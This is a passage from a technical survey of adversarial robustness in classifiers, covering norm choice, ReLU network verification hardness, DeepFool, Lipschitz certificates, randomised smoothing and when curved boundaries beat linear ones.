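The ℓ∞ distance is half the side of the smallest square around the input that touches the boundary. A square around the centre touches the circle at its corners (±t, ±t), where 2t² = 1, so t ≈ 0.71. The ℓ2 distance is 1, so the ratio of the ℓ∞ distance to the ℓ2 distance is about 0.71. A square around (0.5, 0) first touches the circle at the corners (0.5 + t, ±t), where (0.5 + t)² + t² = 1. This gives t ≈ 0.41, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5, so the ratio is about 0.82. A square around (2, 0) touches the circle at the middle of one side, so both distances are 1 and the ratio is 1.

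Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. With a curved boundary, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape. Suppose the inputs (2, 0) and (√2, √2) are equally likely and the circle classifies both correctly. Both are at ℓ2 distance 1 from the circle, so the ℓ2 robust error jumps from 0% to 100% at ε = 1. Their ℓ∞ distances are 1 and 0.71, so the ℓ∞ robust error rises to 50% at ε = 0.71 and to 100% at ε = 1. Göpfert and colleagues produced the same effect with a parabola, x₁² − x₂ = 0, and points at equal ℓ2 distances from it.

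Which of two inputs is more robust can depend on the norm. The input (1.6, 1.6) has an ℓ2 distance of 1.26 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.89, while both distances are 1 at (2, 0), so (1.6, 1.6) is more robust under ℓ2 and less robust under ℓ∞. This reversal cannot happen with a linear classifier. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers are not enough for understanding robustness, because they "neutralize a degree of freedom given by the choice of norm". Their parabola shows that a reversal is possible, but not how much it matters for trained networks. The two distances can differ more in high dimensions, because with n coordinates the ratio of the ℓ∞ distance to the ℓ2 distance can lie anywhere between 1/√n and 1. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that range is 1/28 to 1.

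The shape of the boundary also determines how fast the robust error grows with the radius. If inputs are spread evenly over the square from −2 to 2, the share within ℓ2 distance r of the circle is πr/4 for r up to 1, which is proportional to r. A rougher boundary can bring more inputs within reach of a small change. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) calculates the worst case over broad families of distributions. In one such family, the unavoidable extra error is proportional to r^0.75, so making the allowed change 16 times smaller reduces that error only by a factor of 8.

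### Networks made of flat pieces

Many neural networks have boundaries that are bent rather than curved. Their neurons use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive ("on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Each neuron applies this function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input. The input space therefore divides into pieces with flat sides, and on each piece the score has its own fixed weights.

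A small example is f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. It has four pieces, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂. Its boundary runs along x₂ = 1 from the left to (0, 1), then diagonally to (1, 0), then straight down.

| Input | Neurons that are on | Linear estimate | True ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | both | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | second | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| (0.1, 1.5) | both | 0.42 | 0.51 |
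| (−1, −1) | neither | none | 2 |

The linear formula is exact whenever a ball centred on the input, with the estimated distance as its radius, fits inside the current piece. This is the case at (0.4, 0.4), where the radius is 0.14. At (−0.2, 0.1), the ball extends into the next piece, where the boundary is closer than the estimate. At (0.1, 1.5), it extends into a piece where the boundary is further away than the estimate. At (−1, −1), the score is constant, so the local weights are all zero and give no information about the distance.

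Solving a linear problem on every piece would give the exact radius, but there can be far too many pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the order of n^(kd) pieces for a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each.

### Why exact checking is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if someone who knows a solution can quickly prove that it is correct. Here the solution is an input that violates the property, and the proof is to state which neurons are on and solve one linear problem. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists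 believe that none exists.

A construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from. It translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", are all satisfied.

1. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5.
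2. In each clause, let a, b and c be the values of the three terms, with "not C" counted as 1 minus the value of C. The clause adds ⅔[ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓) to the output.
3. If every input is 0 or 1, this sum is ⅓ when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. For example, two true terms give ⅔ × (½ + ½) − ⅓ = ⅓.
4. Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total output. The highest output in the ball is therefore a third of the largest number of clauses that one can satisfy together.

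Subtracting (m − ½)/3 from the output gives the classifier's score, which is negative at the centre of the ball. The score is positive somewhere in the ball exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether the classifier is robust at the centre for ε = 0.5 also determines whether a solution exists.

Hard problems can still have many easy cases. Checking every combination of on and off for n neurons would mean solving up to 2ⁿ linear problems, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, first ignores the requirement that each neuron follow the ReLU function, then repairs violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the repairs don't solve it. Earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex proved several properties, including robustness around certain inputs, for prototype aircraft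 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

Later work has asked whether some versions of the problem are easier:

- **Weaker properties.** Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, studied three of the properties that Casadio and colleagues had compared: classification robustness, standard robustness (a limit on how far the scores move) and Lipschitz robustness. For ReLU networks and ℓ∞ changes, all three are co-NP-complete, which means that finding a violation is NP-complete. Without ReLUs, so that the network is linear, all three take only polynomial time. Under the ℓ2 norm, classification and standard robustness are at least as hard for ReLU networks, and the usual proof that a violation is quick to confirm breaks down because the ball no longer has flat sides.
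- **Few inputs or few neurons.** Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, going through all the pieces is essentially the best general method. Even with one hidden layer, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking a property for all inputs is co-NP-complete even for networks four neurons wide that are applied repeatedly to their own output. If the number of repetitions has no limit, no algorithm can always approximate the worst-case output.
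- **Random weights.** One might hope that hard cases depend on unusually well-aligned weights. Soltanalian shows that adding random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, does not make exact checking fast for every network, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all of NP. The theorem concerns networks chosen to be difficult. It does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to check.

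Switching definitions therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical choice between complete and incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier can always determine whether the network is robust if it has enough time, but it needs exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation that covers everything the network could do. This takes polynomial time, but the verifier can fail to prove robustness that exists.

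### Attacks as upper bounds

Any change that alters the answer is at least as large as the robust radius, so a successful attack gives an upper bound. A certificate gives a lower bound. The same holds for a whole test set, where

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*DeepFool* is a clear example of an attack that estimates the radius, because it applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point xᵢ, it replaces the score with its tangent and moves to where the tangent is zero:

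xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

The attack then computes a new gradient and repeats the step until the answer changes. For the circle classifier, starting from (2, 0), the point's first coordinate goes from 2 to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. After a tiny extra push across the boundary, the total change is just over 1, almost exactly the true distance. Starting from (0.5, 0), the first step reaches (1.25, 0), where the answer is different, so the attack stops with an upper bound of 0.75, although the true distance is 0.5. The attack cannot take a step from the centre.

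Repeating the linear step corrects the errors from approximating a curve with straight lines, but DeepFool can still head for a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. In the ReLU example, its first step from (−0.2, 0.1) leads straight up to (−0.2, 1). This point lies on the boundary, so the attack stops there with a change of about 0.9, although a diagonal change of 0.78 would have been enough. The original paper calls DeepFool a reliable tool for accurately estimating the smallest change, based on experiments with eight classifiers and three datasets. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. The original paper's experiments compared DeepFool with other attacks, but each attack gives only an upper bound on the true radius, so the comparison cannot show how far the best bound is from that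 radius.

### Lipschitz certificates

The simplest lower bound uses the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score f changes by at most K per unit of change in the input. Then

|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ K‖x' − x‖.

For the answer to change, the score must reach or cross zero, so it must move by at least |f(x)|. Hence ‖x' − x‖ ≥ |f(x)|/K for every x' with a different answer, and

ρ(x) ≥ |f(x)|/K.

For a linear score, the smallest possible K is ‖w‖*, and the bound equals the exact distance. For a curved score, K must be at least the steepest slope anywhere, even if the slope near x is gentle. The circle's score has a slope of up to 4 within distance 2 of the origin. If all inputs lie in that region, the certificate at (2, 0) is 3/4 = 0.75, while the true distance is 1. At (0.5, 0) the certificate is 0.75/4 ≈ 0.19 and the true distance is 0.5, and at the centre they are 0.25 and 1. Using only the slopes inside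 the ball to be certified gives a better bound. Within distance r of (0.5, 0), the slope is at most 2(0.5 + r), which certifies a radius of 0.41.

With several classes, the certificate uses the highest score's lead over the second highest. Brau and colleagues give the ℓ2 version, lead/(√2·K), where K now limits how far the whole vector of scores can move per unit of change in the input. The factor √2 appears because one score can fall while the other rises.

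Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact Lipschitz constant K of a ReLU network is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers is an easy way to get an upper bound, but the bound can be very loose. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always returns its input x, so its constant is 1. Each of its two layers of weights has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. Ten such networks in a row still return x, but the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the certified radius is about a thousandth of the true one.

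Researchers have therefore designed networks for which the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a good bound on the constant of the whole network. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network. A common choice is to use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the ℓ2 length of every vector and so keep the bound fairly tight. Training also has to give the predicted class a large lead in score over the others, or the certified radii will be valid but tiny. Attention layers, which most large language models use, are a problem for this approach because they multiply parts of the input with each other and so have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with certified radii comparable to those of image networks without attention.

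They also compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but the lead fell to zero at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids calculating a network's Lipschitz constant by turning the network into a different classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer of the original, or base, classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and p the probability of the most likely answer. With two classes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

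σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With more classes, the radius is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely answers. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that one can replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which gives a simpler but slightly smaller radius.

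Brau and colleagues explain this as another Lipschitz certificate. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 change in the input, and it is zero on the smoothed classifier's boundary, where both answers are equally likely. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the formula.

For a linear rule, the result is the exact distance. The score of a noisy input is f(x) plus a normal variable with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so the answer stays the same with probability

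p = Φ(|f(x)|/(σ‖w‖₂)).

The certified radius is therefore

σ·Φ⁻¹(p) = σ·|f(x)|/(σ‖w‖₂) = |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

For a linear classifier, the radius from smoothing does not depend on the noise level σ. With weights (3, −4), b = 10 and the input (1, 2), the distance from the input to the boundary is 1. Noise leaves the answer unchanged with probability 97.7% when σ = 0.5 and 69.1% when σ = 2, but the radius is 1 in both cases. The smoothed classifier also gives the same answers as the linear rule.

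*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains this agreement. Among base classifiers with a given p, the one whose answer changes most easily when the input shifts in a given direction is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the shift. The formula has to allow for this worst case, so it may give less than the true radius for every other base classifier. The paper also proves that no larger set of changes than this ℓ2 ball can be certified from the class probabilities at x alone.

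Smoothing changes a classifier when its boundary is curved. For the circle and σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of the centre stays inside the circle with probability 86.5%, which gives the centre a certified radius of 0.55. The original boundary is at distance 1 from the centre, but the smoothed classifier's boundary is a circle of radius about 0.86. With σ = 1, the probability of staying inside is only 39%, so the smoothed classifier labels every point "outside", including the centre. More noise can certify larger radii, but it also removes regions that are small compared with the noise.

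*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) explains that computing p exactly is generally intractable. The standard procedure draws one set of noisy inputs to find the most frequent answer, and a second set to calculate a lower limit for p at a chosen level of confidence. Using this lower limit caps the certified radius even for a linear rule. If all 100,000 noisy inputs get the same answer, the lower limit for p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most 3.8σ, however far away the boundary is.

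The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) put this chance at under 0.1% in typical work and consider even that too high for security-critical uses. More samples can reduce the chance of error, but the method already runs the network thousands or tens of thousands of times per image, so most studies have tested it on no more than 1,000 images.

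### What current methods can certify

Hu and colleagues' own network, LipNeXt, uses orthogonal weights and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design, so a single run gives both the answer and the certificate. Their best networks reached the following ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

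| Images | Radius | Accuracy, unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.42 | 63.6% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.42 | 45.5% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two percentages in each row. These radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of size 0.14 spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values alters each value by about two thirds of one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

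On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for radius 1 and another for radius 0.14, each with two billion weights. At radius 1, certified accuracy is eight percentage points above the earlier result they compare with. At 0.14, it is only half a point above the best earlier network, which also trained on artificially generated images. Larger networks helped on ImageNet, but size alone was not enough on CIFAR-10. Without generated images, quadrupling the number of weights raised accuracy on unchanged images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and the best CIFAR results in the table come from networks that also trained on generated images.

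Generated images have also improved adversarial training. Brau and colleagues report that the best network of this kind, trained on 300 million generated images, keeps about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They don't give a norm or radius for this figure, so it cannot be used as the upper bound for the certified figures. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to a trend fitted by the network's developers, approaching the expected accuracy ceiling of about 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations.

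Certified figures are also only as reliable as the value of K. The false certificates that Tobler and colleagues found came from power iteration, which approaches the true constant from below. Stopping it early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. In one demonstration, a certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. LipNeXt does not use power iteration, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic and approximates some steps that keep its weights orthogonal. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process, not just in the final certification.

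## Can a non-linear classifier be more robust than every accurate linear one?

A non-linear classifier can be more robust than every accurate linear one for some data. If two classes have nearly the same average but differ in how their features combine, every accurate linear classifier has a small robust radius, while a curved boundary can stay far from both classes. For other data, such as two round clusters of equal spread, the most robust classifier is linear. Training may not find a robust curved boundary even where one exists.

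### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, give an example with images of 2 × 2 pixels. Each image contains one bright line, which is vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical images, by a small amount a, and slightly darker in the horizontal ones, by the same amount. With the pixels numbered down the columns, the four possible images are:

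| Image | (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | Sum of pixels | (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, left | (1 + a, 1 + a, a, a) | 2 + 4a | 1 |
| Vertical, right | (a, a, 1 + a, 1 + a) | 2 + 4a | 1 |
| Horizontal, top | (1 − a, −a, 1 − a, −a) | 2 − 4a | −1 |
| Horizontal, bottom | (−a, 1 − a, −a, 1 − a) | 2 − 4a | −1 |

The linear score ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 1 measures overall brightness and classifies all four images correctly. The score is 2a or −2a and its weights have ℓ2 length 1, so the robust radius is 2a at every image. With a = 0.05 the radius is 0.1, and darkening each pixel of a vertical image by 0.05 brings it to the decision boundary. No other accurate linear rule has a larger average radius. If a = 0, no linear rule can classify all four images correctly, because the two classes have the same average image.

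The quadratic score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) measures orientation. The offset a cancels in both differences. To reach the boundary, an attacker must reduce one of the differences from 1 to 0 (in absolute value). The smallest change that does this moves the two pixels in that difference towards each other by ½ each, and its size is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for any a. Applied to the left vertical line, it gives one bright corner, one dark corner and two grey ones, an image that is as much horizontal as vertical.

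At a = 0.05, the quadratic rule's radius is seven times the linear rule's in ℓ2 and ten times in ℓ∞ (0.5 against 0.05). It is also close to the largest average radius that any accurate classifier could achieve. The left vertical and top horizontal images are about 1.43 apart in ℓ2, and a classifier that labels both correctly must switch labels somewhere on the line between them, so their radii sum to at most 1.43. The same holds for the other two images, so no accurate classifier has an average ℓ2 radius above 0.714.

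These radii use the prediction-change definition. The labels on the four images could mean either "vertical" or "bright", so the images alone don't determine whether the linear rule is wrong about the darkened image. Fawzi and colleagues treat orientation as the essence of the task and the larger radius as a sign that the quadratic rule has captured it, which is reasonable if people supply the labels.

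### Upper bounds for linear and quadratic rules

The limit on linear rules comes from the distance between the class means. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with means m₊ and m₋. If a linear rule makes no errors, then |f(x)| = y·f(x) for every input, and its average radius is

E[y(w·x + b)] / ‖w‖₂ = w·(m₊ − m₋) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂.

The constant b cancels because half of the labels are +1 and half are −1. In the line example, the means differ by 2a in each of four pixels, so the distance between them is 4a and the limit is 2a, which the brightness rule reaches.

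A rule that makes errors can have a larger radius. In the extreme case, a rule that always gives the same answer has an infinite one. If every input has length at most M and b = 0, Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear rule with error R has an average radius of at most

½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR.

A quadratic score of the form xᵀAx is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ, so its class averages depend on the second moments E[xᵢxⱼ] instead of the means. Let C₊ and C₋ be the matrices of these moments for the two classes, and let D be the sum of the singular values of ½(C₊ − C₋), which measures how much they differ. For equally common classes, an error-free quadratic rule has an average radius of at most

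2√(K·D).

Here K ≥ 1 bounds how much A's largest positive and most negative eigenvalues can differ in size. When two classes have almost the same mean but very different second moments, the limit for quadratic rules is much higher.

A high upper bound leaves open whether a robust quadratic rule exists. In the 2017 journal version, Fawzi and colleagues warn that the bounds do not imply that every linear rule is less robust than every quadratic one. For the lines, D = 1 + 4a and K = 1, so at a = 0.05 the quadratic bound is 2.19, about three times the 0.714 that no accurate classifier can exceed. The explicit rule (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), not the bound, proves that a robust quadratic rule exists here.

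### Curved boundaries on real images

Fawzi and colleagues also compared support vector machines (SVMs) on real images. An SVM with a kernel is trained to separate the classes by a wide margin in a space of extra features, which produces a curved boundary in the original space. For polynomial kernels, the extra features are products of pixel values. For an RBF (radial basis function) kernel, the score depends on the distance to certain training images, and a narrower kernel lets the boundary bend more sharply.

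One task was to distinguish the digits 4 and 5 from MNIST, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test images. The other was to distinguish airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 of each kind of set. All images had ℓ2 length 1, and the radii are averages over the training images:

| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: ℓ2 radius | Photographs: test error | Photographs: ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
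| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Wide RBF | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Narrow RBF | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The non-linear classifiers were more accurate than the linear ones on both digits and photographs. They were also two to four times as robust on digits, but hardly more robust on photographs. For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

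The comparison is somewhat biased towards the non-linear rules, because Fawzi and colleagues estimated the radii with an attack, which can overstate them when the boundary is curved. The narrow RBF figure would have to be four times too large for its advantage over the linear rule to disappear. That would be a large error, but the experiment does not rule it out.

A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training image, provides a lower bound on robustness without any search. Its answer at a training image cannot change within half the distance to the nearest training image of the other class, so its average radius on these images would be at least 0.36 for the digits and 0.19 for the photographs. For the photographs, that is more than three times the radius of any of the SVMs. Much more robust curved rules therefore existed for the training images, but the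 SVMs did not learn them. The guarantee does not extend to new images, which a nearest-neighbour rule may misclassify.

The theoretical limits only partly explain these results. For the digits, the limit for error-free linear rules is 0.14, but the linear SVM misclassified 4.8% of its training images. Allowing for these errors raises the limit to about 0.24, which is above the quadratic SVM's radius of 0.19. The limit for quadratic rules, 1.4, is uninformative because no rule that fits the training images can have an average radius above 0.72.

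Fawzi and colleagues then tested convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, with one, two and three hidden layers. All had an error of about 35% on CIFAR-10. Adding a second layer clearly increased the radius DeepFool found, adding a third increased it only a little more, and adding filters to a one-layer network made almost no difference. On ImageNet, changes of about 0.3% of the image's length altered the predicted labels of two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

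### Thresholds and noisy binary features

Non-linearity can also reduce the number of training examples that robustness requires. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for data with d features that are each +1 or −1. Class +1 has a hidden pattern θ of plus and minus ones, and class −1 has the opposite pattern. Each feature of an example independently matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. Their theorems cover values of τ around d^(−1/4):

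- **Accuracy.** A single example x with label y is enough. The linear rule with weights w = yx has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%.
- **Robustness with a linear rule.** For ℓ∞ changes of size ε below 3τ, the expected robust error of any linear learning method stays at or above 50% − γ if it has at most about ε²γ²d/log(d/γ) examples. When ε is comparable to τ, this is on the order of √d examples, apart from the logarithm. Above 3τ, no linear rule has a small robust error, however much data it learns from.
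- **Robustness with a threshold.** If the classifier first replaces every feature by its sign, a single example again gives an error of at most 1%, for every ε below 1.

Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so that each feature matches its pattern 60% of the time. A linear rule with the correct sign for every weight gets an average contribution of 2τ = 0.2 per feature towards the right answer, and an attacker can cancel it by shifting each feature by about 0.2. A rule learned from one example has only 60% of the signs right, which lowers the average contribution to 0.04. With equal-sized weights, the ℓ∞ changes that 99% of inputs withstand are roughly:

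| Classifier | Training examples | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.017 |
| Linear, majority vote for each sign | 101 | 0.17 |
| Linear, all signs correct | unlimited | 0.18 |
| Threshold, then linear | 1 | just under 1 |

A change smaller than 1 cannot flip the sign of +1 or −1, so the threshold restores the original input exactly and the attack has no effect.

MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on them. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed functions of each pixel, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). Their difference is constant for pixels below ε and for pixels above 1 − ε, so later layers can use it to ignore any change of up to ε to a fully black or white pixel. Networks with this layer needed far fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, even ordinary training then gave robustness close to the best known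 in 2018. The layer helped by supplying a suitable non-linearity, not by adding flexibility, since the original network could have learned the same functions.

On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the same layer made no significant difference. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

### When more flexibility does not help

The saving in examples disappears if the features have a continuous spread. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The class means are θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and σ is on the order of d^(1/4). One example is again enough for a linear rule with an error of at most 1%. But for any learning method, linear or not, the expected robust error is almost 50% if the number of examples is at most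 about

ε²√d / log d.

The proof treats θ as random. After a few examples, the best estimate of θ is a vector z with only small coordinates. Given these examples, new inputs are centred on z for class +1 and on −z for class −1. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attack does not depend on the learning method.

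The simplest linear method nearly matches this limit. It averages the examples, each multiplied by its label, and produces a robust classifier from about ε²√d examples when ε is at most ¼. A more flexible model can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

These results are compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, and for linear rules such a guarantee already takes on the order of d examples. Schmidt and colleagues' data are unusually easy for ordinary learning, so the number of examples needed for robust learning on their data can be larger by more than a constant factor.

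The gap can also occur when the classes do not overlap. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, study distributions on which some linear rule is accurate and robust at radius r for every input. On the hardest of these, a linear rule learned from n examples in d dimensions has an expected robust error of order d/n, while a maximum-margin rule has an ordinary error of order 1/n. If some linear rule is accurate and robust at the larger radius r + γ, with γ not too small, a learned linear rule can also reach a robust error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension.

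With unlimited data, a curved boundary might still be better than a flat one. For two Gaussian classes of equal spread and ℓ2 changes, it is not. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that the classifier with the lowest robust error is linear. Let the class means be μ and −μ, the standard deviation 1 and the share of class +1 π. For ε < ‖μ‖₂, the best rule answers +1 when

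(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ·x > ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

The robust error for a class is the probability that a point from that class falls in the misclassified region or within ε of it. Among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by ε in every direction. Replacing a curved boundary with a suitable flat one therefore never increases the robust error.

If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero and the most accurate rule is also the most robust. With ‖μ‖₂ = 2, this rule has an ordinary error of 2.3% and a robust error of 6.7% at ε = 0.5, and no neural network could do better on either. If the classes are unequal, accuracy and robustness conflict. With ‖μ‖₂ = 1, ε = 0.5 and only 20% of inputs in class +1, the most accurate rule has an ordinary error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%, while the most robust rule has errors of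 13.7% and 18.6%, respectively. Both rules are linear, so the conflict doesn't come from a lack of flexibility in the classifier.

The results for ℓ∞ changes are less complete. Dobriban and colleagues prove that a linear rule is optimal if the class means differ in only one feature. For other means, they find the best among linear rules. It moves each coordinate of μ towards zero by ε and ignores any coordinate smaller than ε in magnitude. They credit Bhagoji and co-authors with proving that linear rules are optimal for equally common Gaussian classes under a wide range of attacks, including ℓ∞.

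*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in the Gaussian model, if a linear classifier may fail on a fixed share of the changes to an input, however small, its lowest achievable error approaches the ordinary error as the dimension grows. If the classifier must withstand every change, a gap between the two errors remains.

### Curved boundaries that are too close to the data

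A flexible classifier can also achieve high accuracy by placing its boundary very close to one class. Dobriban and colleagues describe earlier work on Gaussian classes with different spreads. When one class is extremely thin in some direction, almost all of its points lie near the most accurate classifier's boundary.

A two-feature example makes this concrete. Let classes A and B be equally common and centred on the origin. Class A has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, while class B has 1 along x₁ and only 0.01 along x₂. The most accurate rule answers B inside a strip around the line x₂ = 0. Its errors can be compared with those of a wider strip and of a flat boundary that answers B below it:

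| Rule | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| B if \|x₂\| < 0.03 | 1.3% | 53% |
| B if \|x₂\| < 0.08 | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| B if x₂ < 0.08 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The narrow strip is the most accurate rule and the least robust. Every correctly classified input of class B is within about 0.03 of the strip's edge, so an attacker can push all of them out. The wider strip is far more robust but two percentage points less accurate. Both strips need a non-linear score, and training for accuracy alone favours the narrow one.

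Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound how far a robust classifier can be from the most accurate one when the shape of the classifiers is unrestricted. They use the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of one set to the nearest point of the other. For small ε and any norm, this distance is at most of order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the most accurate classifier is. They contrast this result with earlier work in which simple families of classifiers could not be both robust and accurate. In the strip example, moving each edge by 0.05, the same as ε, was enough.

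### How many parameters robustness requires

A classifier that fits noisy training labels may need many parameters to keep its boundary away from the data. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a limit on the average ℓ2 radius of such classifiers. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers that training can choose from, which is roughly the number of parameters, and let n be the number of examples. They assume that p is at least n, that even the best available classifier makes some errors on new data, and that the inputs are spread out in the way that points on a high-dimensional sphere are. If a classifier's training error is clearly below that best achievable error, its average radius is, with high probability, at most of order

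√(p/(nd)),

provided that d is large. With about as many parameters as examples, the limit is of order 1/√d, which is small compared with inputs of length about 1. A radius that does not shrink with the dimension requires about nd parameters. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 colour values each, that would be roughly 150 million, although von Berg and colleagues note that the relevant dimension may be lower if real images occupy only a small part of the input space.

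The theorem shows that having enough parameters is necessary, but leaves open whether it is also sufficient. This doesn't conflict with the optimal linear rules for Gaussian classes, which have only about d parameters. With many more examples than parameters, a linear rule cannot fit the noise in its training labels, so the theorem does not apply to it.

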